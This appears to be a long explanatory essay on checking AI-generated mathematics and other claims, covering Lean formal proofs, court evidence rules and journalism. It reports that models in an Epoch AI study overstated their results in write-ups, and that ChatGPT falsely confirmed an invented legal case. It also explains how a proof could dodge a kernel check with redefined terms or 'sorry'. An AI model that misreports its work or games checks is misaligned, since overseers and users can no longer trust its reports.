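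Errors can also spread between papers in such a release. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other manuscripts from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of three such papers had an independent 5% chance of containing a serious error, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one error affected the final result. A referee who checked every line of only the last paper could miss an error in the other two.

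Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) summarised interviews with more than three dozen mathematicians. Some celebrated the results, while others used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". An association that was formed to protect mathematics from AI complained that mathematicians had never asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

### What a computer can check

Nobody had to read the proofs in part of the release to know that they were valid. OpenAI had translated the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) into Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A formal proof spells out every step so precisely that a computer program can test whether it follows from the axioms. Lean does this with a small program called the kernel. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised definitions and theorems.

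A dishonest or careless author might still try to get around the kernel. One trick is to redefine a term so that a hard theorem becomes trivial. Another is to leave a gap marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's developers therefore built Comparator, which Adamczewski and Bloom use in their benchmark of open Erdős problems. It works in four steps:

1. It takes a statement that the checkers trust and compiles it separately from the submitted proof.
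2. It confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions.
3. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, which also rules out "sorry".
4. It replays the whole proof through the kernel.

People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in. A bug in any of these could let a false proof through, but experts can study these few programs once instead of studying every proof.

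This check is far more reliable than refereeing. Referees miss most planted errors, but the kernel tests the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first. The author's honesty and the persuasiveness of the prose don't affect the result. In one of the October manuscripts, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. An outsider has replicated the Lean check of that proof.

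The absence of a Lean proof is much weaker evidence, because a correct argument may be hard to formalise. It may rely on standard results that are not yet in Mathlib, which the author would have to prove first. The other 58% of OpenAI's manuscripts were therefore unverified, which is different from having failed a check.

### What people still have to judge

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to decide whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. If the translation is wrong, the kernel does not detect the error, and the result is a theorem that noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls "true and off target".

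A team led by Tsoukalas ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements based on Erdős's problems, and it settled nine of them. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. The agent had settled two of the three parts of another problem, and only a variant of a sixth.

The answer to Problem 741 depends on which meaning of "density" is used. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of all whole numbers that the set contains in the long run. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density, its highest and lowest long-run values. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the question for lower density is still open. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved, but Lean cannot check which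 density Erdős meant.

As of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. This check should be quick for some results. The statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition, so there is little room for a mistake or a trick. A statement that depends on many new definitions takes longer to check because the reader has to examine each definition.

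It also matters who writes the formal statement. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 formal conjectures. They took 50 from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains and generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom compared each of those 18 with the original problem. An AI system had to prove or disprove the statements and could not change them. In OpenAI's August release, by contrast, the model that found the arguments also formalised them, so an outsider needs to check the wording of the formal statements more carefully.

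Novelty is harder to judge, because experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a clever repackaging of old ones. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques, although others, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous. The zeta proof shows how much a result's importance can differ from its originality. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined seeing without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

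It can also be unclear who deserves credit when one person chooses the problem and writes the prompts, an AI system produces the argument, and another person spends days finding and repairing a gap. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The announcement set off an argument about authorship and standards, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts. People who expect no credit for checking results may do less of it.

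### Proof as a social process

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of formal proofs long before AI systems could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in other work, which tends to expose mistakes.

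"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) criticized program verification, the attempt to prove that software meets its specification. It argued that such proofs are so long and tedious that nobody would read or discuss them, so they would never earn the trust that mathematicians give to an ordinary theorem. It added that the step from what people want to a formal specification must be informal.

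Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a general election could not settle the question. Edsger Dijkstra called an early version of the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages.

Lamport's side has the better case today on validity. A complete Lean proof could not contain a sign error like the one in October, because the kernel would reject the faulty step even if nobody had read it. But DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right about the informal step, as the dispute over density shows. Using a theorem is also a good test of its wording, since a mathematician who tries to apply a badly stated result will often notice the problem.

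The same disagreement has returned with AI-generated proofs. The group theorist Marco Trombetti accepts that Lean certifies logical correctness, but he argues in *ProofForum* (2026) that a formally correct proof may still be one that people cannot understand, teach or reuse. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true and which of its assumptions are essential. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in late October took a similar position. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the construction of shared libraries.

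If a theorem has a formal proof and its formal statement has been settled, it matters little to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true that nobody understands the proof. Without a formal proof, somebody has to follow the argument to check it.

### Volunteers who repair and explain proofs

Trombetti created ProofForum as a public place to do that work. Anyone can post an AI-generated proof, and others can identify gaps, propose corrections, point out earlier work or certify that the argument seems correct. Trombetti compares it to GitHub, where programmers share and revise code. A proof would gradually gain what he calls "collective mathematical confidence", and the site would record who had contributed what. It would also show which approaches had failed, so that others don't pay to repeat the same computation.

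Trombetti has submitted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory, without checking every detail. He regards this as part of the experiment, since a reader may find an error, an earlier proof or a useful idea. However, nobody is required to check the solutions. Volunteers will probably choose the problems they care about, and a proof may have drawn no objections only because nobody has read it. Journals have the same difficulty with corrections.

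In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI's manuscripts can be hard to understand and may lack citations. On 24 October they opened a shared repository for rewriting the manuscripts, invited everyone from students to professors to take part, and asked for reviewers in each field. Clearer manuscripts would make errors easier to find, but the volunteers are doing work that a human author would normally have done before asking anyone to read the paper. The mathematicians at Harvard conceded that adapting to AI may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, and called for universities to reward a wider range of scholarly work.

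### Asking for prompts, costs and failures

A laboratory can make checking easier by disclosing how it obtained a result. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has tried to set rules for such disclosure. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an advisory board, but they decided to create an independent group. The members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing restricting their public statements, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

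AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before the October release. AGMAI recommended that for every result, laboratories disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Laboratories should also search the literature for related ideas and cite them, formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly which ones they have not formalised. Papers should go in a repository that records every change and that no AI company controls. AGMAI also recommended that laboratories help pay for the work of understanding their results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding how to spend the money.

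When a laboratory releases many results at once, the group also wants to know how the laboratory chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and not failures.

The number of failed attempts matters to a checker because it affects what share of the announced results are false. Suppose a model correctly solves 335 of 4,000 problems, and its own checks mistakenly pass 1% of the 3,665 failed attempts. The announced results will include about 37 false ones out of 372, or one in ten. If the model had tried only 400 problems and solved the same 335, the same checks would pass less than one false result on average. A reader who sees only the announced results cannot tell these two cases apart.

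OpenAI followed some of this advice. It disclosed the approximate number of problems attempted, but released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository with rules for revisions, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to keep looking for a community-hosted alternative. It rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, arguing that such tests help it develop better tools for science.

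The omissions do not weaken a result with a sound Lean proof, since the kernel checks the proof regardless of how the author found it. They matter more for unformalised results and for judging what the model can do without human guidance. A benchmark can be designed to provide some of the missing information. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with no human help and $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. These results are little guide to the abilities of OpenAI's newer internal model, but readers can at least see every failure.

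### Using AI to find errors

AI systems can also check papers that have no formal proof. For a study by MathArena, a project that evaluates AI on mathematics, Dekoninck, Gehrunger and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from preprints and search for explicit counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to show that a theorem is false as stated, and it is usually much easier to verify than a long proof. The team had each counterexample verified and then classified the errors by severity. Gehrunger summarised the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

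| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks major errors probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. Many colleagues have told him they now do this before posting a paper. But he also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to detect. In August and September, more than a quarter of new preprints acknowledged using AI.

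If authors are correcting their mistakes, the literature has become more reliable, but if AI-generated errors are harder for the model to detect, the papers may be no better than before and the check has become weaker. Both explanations could be true, and the error rates alone cannot separate them. Researchers could test this by planting the same kinds of error in human-written and AI-generated papers and comparing how many the model finds.

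The size of the fall is also uncertain. The 1.5% rate represents only two of 137 papers, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 0.2% and 5%. The fall in minor errors is based on larger numbers and makes it less likely that the overall change is due to chance. The method is also limited to exposing false theorems. It cannot detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample.

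About 420 of the manuscripts in OpenAI's release had no Lean proof of the main result. If 6% of them contained major errors, as in the earlier preprints, about 25 would need serious reworking. The real number could be much higher or lower, since the model probably makes different kinds of mistakes than the preprints' authors did.

### Research without formal proofs

Most research outside mathematics has nothing like Lean. An AI agent may run an experiment correctly and still draw a conclusion the results do not support, or answer the wrong question. Two 2026 studies of AI agents doing machine-learning research give some idea of how often such errors could happen, though both are very small.

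In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors, who were unusually well placed to judge because they had worked on the questions, rejected both results. Few claims at the frontier will have such a reader. Two cases are also too few to estimate an error rate.

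In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

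Epoch could detect the exaggeration because it had measured the human method's gain and could compare the agents' methods with that gain. A referee with only the write-ups would have had to rerun the experiments to detect it.

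## Courts and the adversarial testing of evidence

A court can order a company to hand over its raw data, internal emails and failed tests, and can punish it for hiding any of them, whereas a peer reviewer usually sees only what the author chose to submit. Courts also leave the search for errors to the opposing side, which has a strong reason to find them. AI debate, in which two models argue before a judge, copies this arrangement.

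### From complaint to verdict

Judges lead more of the investigation in much of Europe than in US federal courts, where the parties do most of it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, for example, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects.

Such a case begins with discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before the trial. An expert witness has to submit a report with their opinions and the data they considered, so the other side's experts can look for mistakes in advance.

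The judge then decides which experts the jury may hear. For most of the twentieth century, many courts asked only whether the expert's field generally accepted the method. In 1993, in the Bendectin case, the Supreme Court gave federal judges a more active role. It told them to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it.

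The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and reanalyses of older data, while the published studies of patients had found no link. An appeals court rejected their testimony in 1995, and the case ended without a trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in 2023, the party calling an expert must now show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case.

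Experts who pass the screening testify and then face cross-examination. The opposing lawyer can ask about their assumptions, the data they left out, their fee and any earlier statements that contradict their testimony. The jury, or a judge sitting alone, then decides whether the party with the burden of proof has met it. In most civil cases a claim must be more likely true than not, while in criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

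The standard of proof sets the balance between two kinds of error. When the claim is that a defendant committed a crime, a stricter standard rejects more false accusations (a higher detection rate) but also more true ones (a higher false-alarm rate). An acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove its case, so using acquittals to label accusations as false would produce many wrong labels.

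Few claims go through the whole procedure. Pew Research Center found that 2% of federal criminal defendants went to trial in 2018, while 90% pleaded guilty. Most civil cases settle or end on a motion. The prospect of cross-examination may discourage weak claims, but a plea or a settlement does not test the evidence as a trial does.

### Why appeals seldom reopen the facts

The losing side can appeal, but an appeals court normally works from the written record and hears no new witnesses. It mainly asks whether the trial judge applied the law correctly and followed a fair procedure. It accepts a judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and it does not overturn a conviction for lack of evidence if any rational jury could have convicted. It also gives trial judges wide latitude over which experts to admit.

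Appeals courts generally defer to the factual findings made at trial, usually on the grounds that the jury and the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appeals judges did not. Retrying every case would also be expensive, a second jury might not do better than the first, and people need their disputes to end. These are good reasons in a system meant to settle disputes, but the deference makes an appeal a poor way to find factual errors. If an expert was convincing but wrong, the written record will probably look sound to the appeals judges.

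After a verdict, new evidence has to come in through separate procedures, which have deadlines. A federal defendant generally has three years from the verdict to request a new trial based on newly discovered evidence. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that new evidence of innocence does not normally entitle a state prisoner to relief in federal court if the original trial was fair, though it left room for an exceptional death-penalty case. Courts deliberately close questions, whereas a scientific finding stays open to challenge indefinitely.

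### How often verdicts are wrong

Researchers can't plant errors in real trials, so they have compared juries with judges. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. The jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in only 3%. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2005 with more than 300 trials in four places and found a similar rate of agreement.

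As with the NeurIPS committees, agreement does not reveal who was right, but it limits how accurate the juries are likely to be. Suppose that judge and jury err independently and that each is right with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The newer data show an agreement rate of about 77%, which gives a *p* of about 87%. Bruce Spencer, a statistician who analysed those data in 2007, estimated that the juries were right in no more than 87% of the cases. The true figure is probably lower, because judge and jury heard the same witnesses and lawyers and could make the same mistakes.

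With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated the two kinds of error separately. Juries convicted 25% of the defendants who deserved acquittal and acquitted 14% of those who deserved conviction, and about 10% of convictions were wrong. Juries therefore detected 75% of false accusations, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. By the formula in the first section, these figures imply that about 28% of the defendants deserved acquittal. That is possible, since people who are plainly guilty often plead guilty and never reach a jury, but it is high enough to warrant caution about the model. The sample was also not representative of all trials.

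In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated the error rate for death sentences. US courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated by the end of that period. This share understates the errors, because proving innocence takes years and many prisoners leave death row before then, often because courts change their sentences to life imprisonment. Lawyers and judges then give their cases much less attention.

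To correct for this, the team used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. For each year *t* after sentencing, the method takes the number of prisoners still under threat of execution, *n*ₜ, and the number who win exoneration that year, *e*ₜ:

cumulative chance of exoneration = 1 − (1 − *e*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *e*₂/*n*₂) … (1 − *e*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Roughly 4.1% of prisoners sentenced to death would have been exonerated if all of them had stayed on death row for 21 years and received the same scrutiny (95% confidence interval, 2.8% to 5.2%). This estimate assumes that prisoners who left death row were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues consider 4.1% a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent prisoners never find the proof they need.

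The gap between 1.6% and 4.1% matters for any institution that measures its accuracy by counting corrections. The count depends on how hard people look for errors, and few people investigate the cases of prisoners with short sentences. Correction is also slow. The National Registry of Exonerations recorded 147 exonerations in the United States in 2024, of people who had been imprisoned for an average of 13.5 years. The average biomedical retraction took less than three years.

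### Forensic methods that courts accepted for decades

Some wrongful convictions depended on techniques that nobody had properly tested. For decades FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hair under a microscope and told juries that the hairs matched. In 2002 an FBI study checked 80 such matches with DNA and found that nine paired hairs from different people. In 2015 the bureau reported that its examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of the first 268 trials it had reviewed in which hair testimony had helped the prosecution.

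Dentists have matched bite marks to suspects' teeth in American courts since the 1970s. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the president concluded that the technique fell far short of scientific standards. The FBI also traced bullets by the composition of their lead for more than thirty years, but stopped in 2005 after the National Research Council criticised how examiners interpreted the results.

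Cross-examination should have exposed these weaknesses, but it works only if the opposing lawyer knows what to ask. Many defendants could not afford an expert, and the available experts often practised the same technique. Once one court had admitted a method, other judges could cite that decision instead of examining the method again. A hundred rulings in favour of bite-mark evidence might therefore contain little more information than the first. Much of the correction came from outside the courts, when biologists developed DNA tests that could answer the same question more reliably.

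*Daubert* was supposed to make judges better at this screening. In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state trial judges, most of whom supported their role in screening evidence. But only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates, one of the factors *Daubert* tells judges to consider. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better, which are the tests that let a judge rely on other people's opinions of a method.

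In 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that one side in a case wanted to use as evidence. Some versions were sound, and others had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not significantly affect whether the judges would admit the study.

Opposing experts may help jurors less than they are supposed to in an adversarial system. In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors heard an expert describe either a sound or a flawed study, and some also heard an opposing expert criticise it. The criticism made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether or not the study was flawed. Such scepticism leads jurors to reject more flawed studies but also more sound ones, so their verdicts may be no more accurate overall. The experiment was a short simulation, and real jurors hear more evidence and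 can discuss it for days.

### Court filings with invented citations

Language models sometimes invent legal precedents, and lawyers and people representing themselves have copied them into court filings. These false claims are now common in court and very easy to check. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. At the end of 2025 it held more than 700 cases, not counting inventions that nobody noticed. Charlotin said that new cases rose during that year from about two a week to two or three a day.

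Opposing lawyers or the judge's staff usually discover that a cited case doesn't exist when they try to look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that drew attention to the practice of citing such cases, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions that the other side had cited. One of the lawyers who filed them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. Checking the citation in an independent legal database would have taken a few minutes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

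Looking up cited cases is a simple check, but it fails when nobody does it. In a Georgia divorce dispute, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and an appeals court set it aside in 2025. That year, a retired judge overseeing part of a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm found a brief persuasive, looked up the authorities it cited to learn more, and discovered that some did not exist. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. Two federal judges also withdrew rulings in 2025 and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI to draft them.

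Sanctions for citing cases invented by AI have ranged from warnings to fines and referrals to professional bodies. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers and removed three of them from a case. These penalties apply to the people who sign the filings and do not stop the model from generating fake cases for other users.

Expert witnesses can make the same mistake. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, because it cited articles that an AI system had invented. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help write a report.

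Courts have become good at catching invented citations because the opposing side can check whether a case exists without knowing whether the legal argument is right. It is harder to catch a lawyer citing a real case for a point it does not support, because someone has to read and understand the decision, which may take hours.

### Defamation suits over false AI statements

People have also sued AI companies for defamation over statements their AI systems generated. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the statement was false, reached someone else and caused harm, and that the publisher was at fault. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

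Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had soon established that the story was false, so the judge held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. The judge also found no proof that OpenAI was at fault or that Walters was harmed.

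Other American claims ended before any court decided whether the company was liable. Meta settled in August 2025 with the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the Capitol riot. A judge in Maryland sent a claim against Microsoft to private arbitration in 2024. By late 2025 no American defamation case over AI output had reached a jury. In Germany, however, a Hamburg court that year ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about how a campaign group was funded.

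The parties in the cases against OpenAI and Meta argued over responsibility, because the statements were easy to prove false. A company can therefore win even when its model was plainly wrong. Defamation law would be even less useful against a claim that nobody can check, since the person suing usually has to prove that it is false. The law also protects reputations, so a false statement about a protein or a theorem gives nobody grounds to sue for defamation.

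### Proposed Rule 707

The rules are less clear when someone offers an AI system's conclusion as evidence. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a face-recognition program and tells the jury that it identified the defendant. Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, and the officer isn't one. The officer may not know how the program works or how often it is wrong, and lawyers cannot cross-examine the program.

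Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks American rules of evidence can handle most AI evidence. But according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to fill this gap with a new Rule 707. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2025), reproduces the draft. The draft rule applied to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness would have to satisfy Rule 702 to give the same conclusion. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

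In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department's representative opposed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, members did not necessarily support the version they had advanced but wanted to hear from others.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, counted 59 written comments on the rule by the February deadline. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

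The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already applied, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, supported the rule's goals but argued that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. A party might see the rule as permission to replace an expert, whom the other side can cross-examine, with a program.

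These two objections depend on what judges do now. A rule that sets conditions for admitting AI conclusions that no expert supports could let more in if judges already exclude them, and would keep some out if judges admit them without any screening. It would change little if judges already apply the standards of Rule 702.

Accounts differ on whether AI evidence is already being offered in court without an expert. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Justice Department also described the problem as an anticipated one. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May 2026 that defenders were already seeing AI evidence without an expert. Both accounts could be true, because many rulings on evidence never appear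 in a written opinion and a search of the case law would miss them.

Owens and Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who had worked on the draft from the beginning, illustrated the problem with software made by Cellebrite. An expert may be unnecessary if a program only copies the contents of a phone, but analysing the messages to work out which contacts are most important is an expert's job. Roth pointed out that a judge can currently admit that analysis through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny, and called this untenable.

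Roth's reply seems to answer the Justice Department's objection that a rule would be redundant because judges can already demand an expert under their general power to manage a trial. Judges don't have to use their power to screen evidence, and given the record on hair and bite-mark evidence, it would be optimistic to rely on them to question a technical method when no rule tells them to.

The committee also revised the draft to meet the second objection. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machine-generated evidence, and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

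An explanatory note to the revised draft suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert could overcome this problem by explaining how the developer trained the system and showing that it rarely makes mistakes.

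That last route is the most relevant to AI systems that outperform every available expert, because a court could accept their conclusions without following their reasoning. But measuring an error rate requires questions with known answers. A face-recognition program can be tested on photographs of people whose identities are certain. When a system claims that an untested chemical will cause cancer in thirty years, its record on older chemicals helps only if the new one is similar enough to them. The judge would also have to decide whether it is, probably after hearing experts who disagree.

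### Deepfakes

Courts face a different problem when a party presents AI output as a genuine recording. Under the existing standard for authenticity, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that a video is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in the video may meet that standard, even though the witness could be sincerely mistaken.

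The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for this situation. A party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely authentic than not. The first step is meant to prevent lawyers from casting doubt on every genuine recording just by mentioning deepfakes.

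Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could take that first step if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agreed that it would be difficult but said there may be other signs, such as which device the file came from. He also told the committee that even the companies building deepfake tools had no reliable detector. OpenAI gave a similar warning in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

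In a survey of all federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a dispute over whether evidence was a deepfake. The survey counted disputes, so it would miss a forgery that fooled everyone. In one case, a defendant had pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after fabricated recordings led to another person's indictment, but the forgery came up only at sentencing.

### The drafts after the autumn meeting

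On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance either draft and to consult technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that, with this delay, no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October in Boston. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil court rules, shows that the questions for that meeting still included whether either rule was needed.

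Rule 707 is still a draft and looks unlikely to be adopted. Bellin's abstract, which appeared on the day of the meeting, treats the published version as dead and notes that the states have not agreed on a solution either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, partly because they cannot agree on a definition of AI. The committee that would have to approve any new draft for publication next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Until a rule takes effect, each trial judge must decide how closely to examine an AI system's conclusion when it is offered without an expert witness.

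## Journalism, fact-checking and crowd-written notes

Courts examine only disputes that someone brings to them, and often take years. Journalists choose their own subjects and publish within days or hours, so they can check many more claims, but they can't force anyone to hand over documents or answer questions. Social media platforms have given part of this work to volunteers, and since 2025 AI systems have written many of the corrections the volunteers judge.

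### How a newsroom checks a story

A reporter usually starts with someone who says something happened, and asks how that person knows. The reporter then looks for a second source who didn't get the story from the first, and for documents that should exist if the story is true, such as contracts, emails or court files. Before publication, the reporter puts the main allegations to the people they concern and gives them time to answer. This right of reply is fair to them, and it also catches mistakes, because they have a strong reason to point out a wrong date or a missing fact.

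An editor reads the draft and asks what supports each doubtful sentence. If the story could damage someone's reputation, a lawyer considers whether the publisher could defend it in court. A few magazines also employ checkers who call the sources again and go through the text line by line. Routine stories get far less attention, and a reporter with an hour to write may have only one interview and a press release.

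All of these steps can fail together. In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published an account of a gang rape at the University of Virginia and retracted it the following April. Columbia University's journalism school reviewed the failure at the magazine's request and found that the reporter had relied on the accuser, had not spoken to three friends who could have contradicted her, and had asked the fraternity for comment without giving enough detail for a useful answer. An editor, a checker and a lawyer had seen the story, but they worked mainly from the reporter's material and so had the same gap in their evidence. Reporters at *The Washington Post* found the friends within weeks of publication.

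Newsrooms are best at checking events and statements. If a story concerns a mathematical proof or the effect of a drug, the reporter usually can't evaluate the claim and asks independent experts. If the experts can't judge it either, the reporter can still accurately write that a company has announced the result, even if the result is false.

### How many stories contain errors

The largest American survey of newspaper accuracy dates from 2005. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to the people cited in them as primary sources, according to Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006). The Swiss newspaper mistakenly reported that 61% of the stories contained factual inaccuracies. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the 61% includes subjective errors, which are matters of emphasis or interpretation, and that nearly half of the stories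 contained a factual error.

Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl later used the same method in Europe. Sources found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories they reviewed and 52% of the Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States. Poynter (2012) reported that misquotations and inaccurate headlines were the most common factual errors in the American and Swiss papers. Errors in ages and addresses, which are easy to look up, were the rarest. Most sources in both countries blamed errors on the journalist's poor understanding of the subject, which suggests that reporting would be less reliable on claims that even specialists struggle to follow.

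In this method, the source decides what counts as an error, so the surveys can overcount or undercount errors. A source may regret an accurate quotation and call it wrong. Sources can judge only the parts of a story they know about, and a spokesman who gave the reporter a false figure will confirm that the newspaper printed it correctly. The surveys therefore measure how faithfully newspapers reproduce what their sources know or say, and could miss a falsehood that the source believes or wants to spread.

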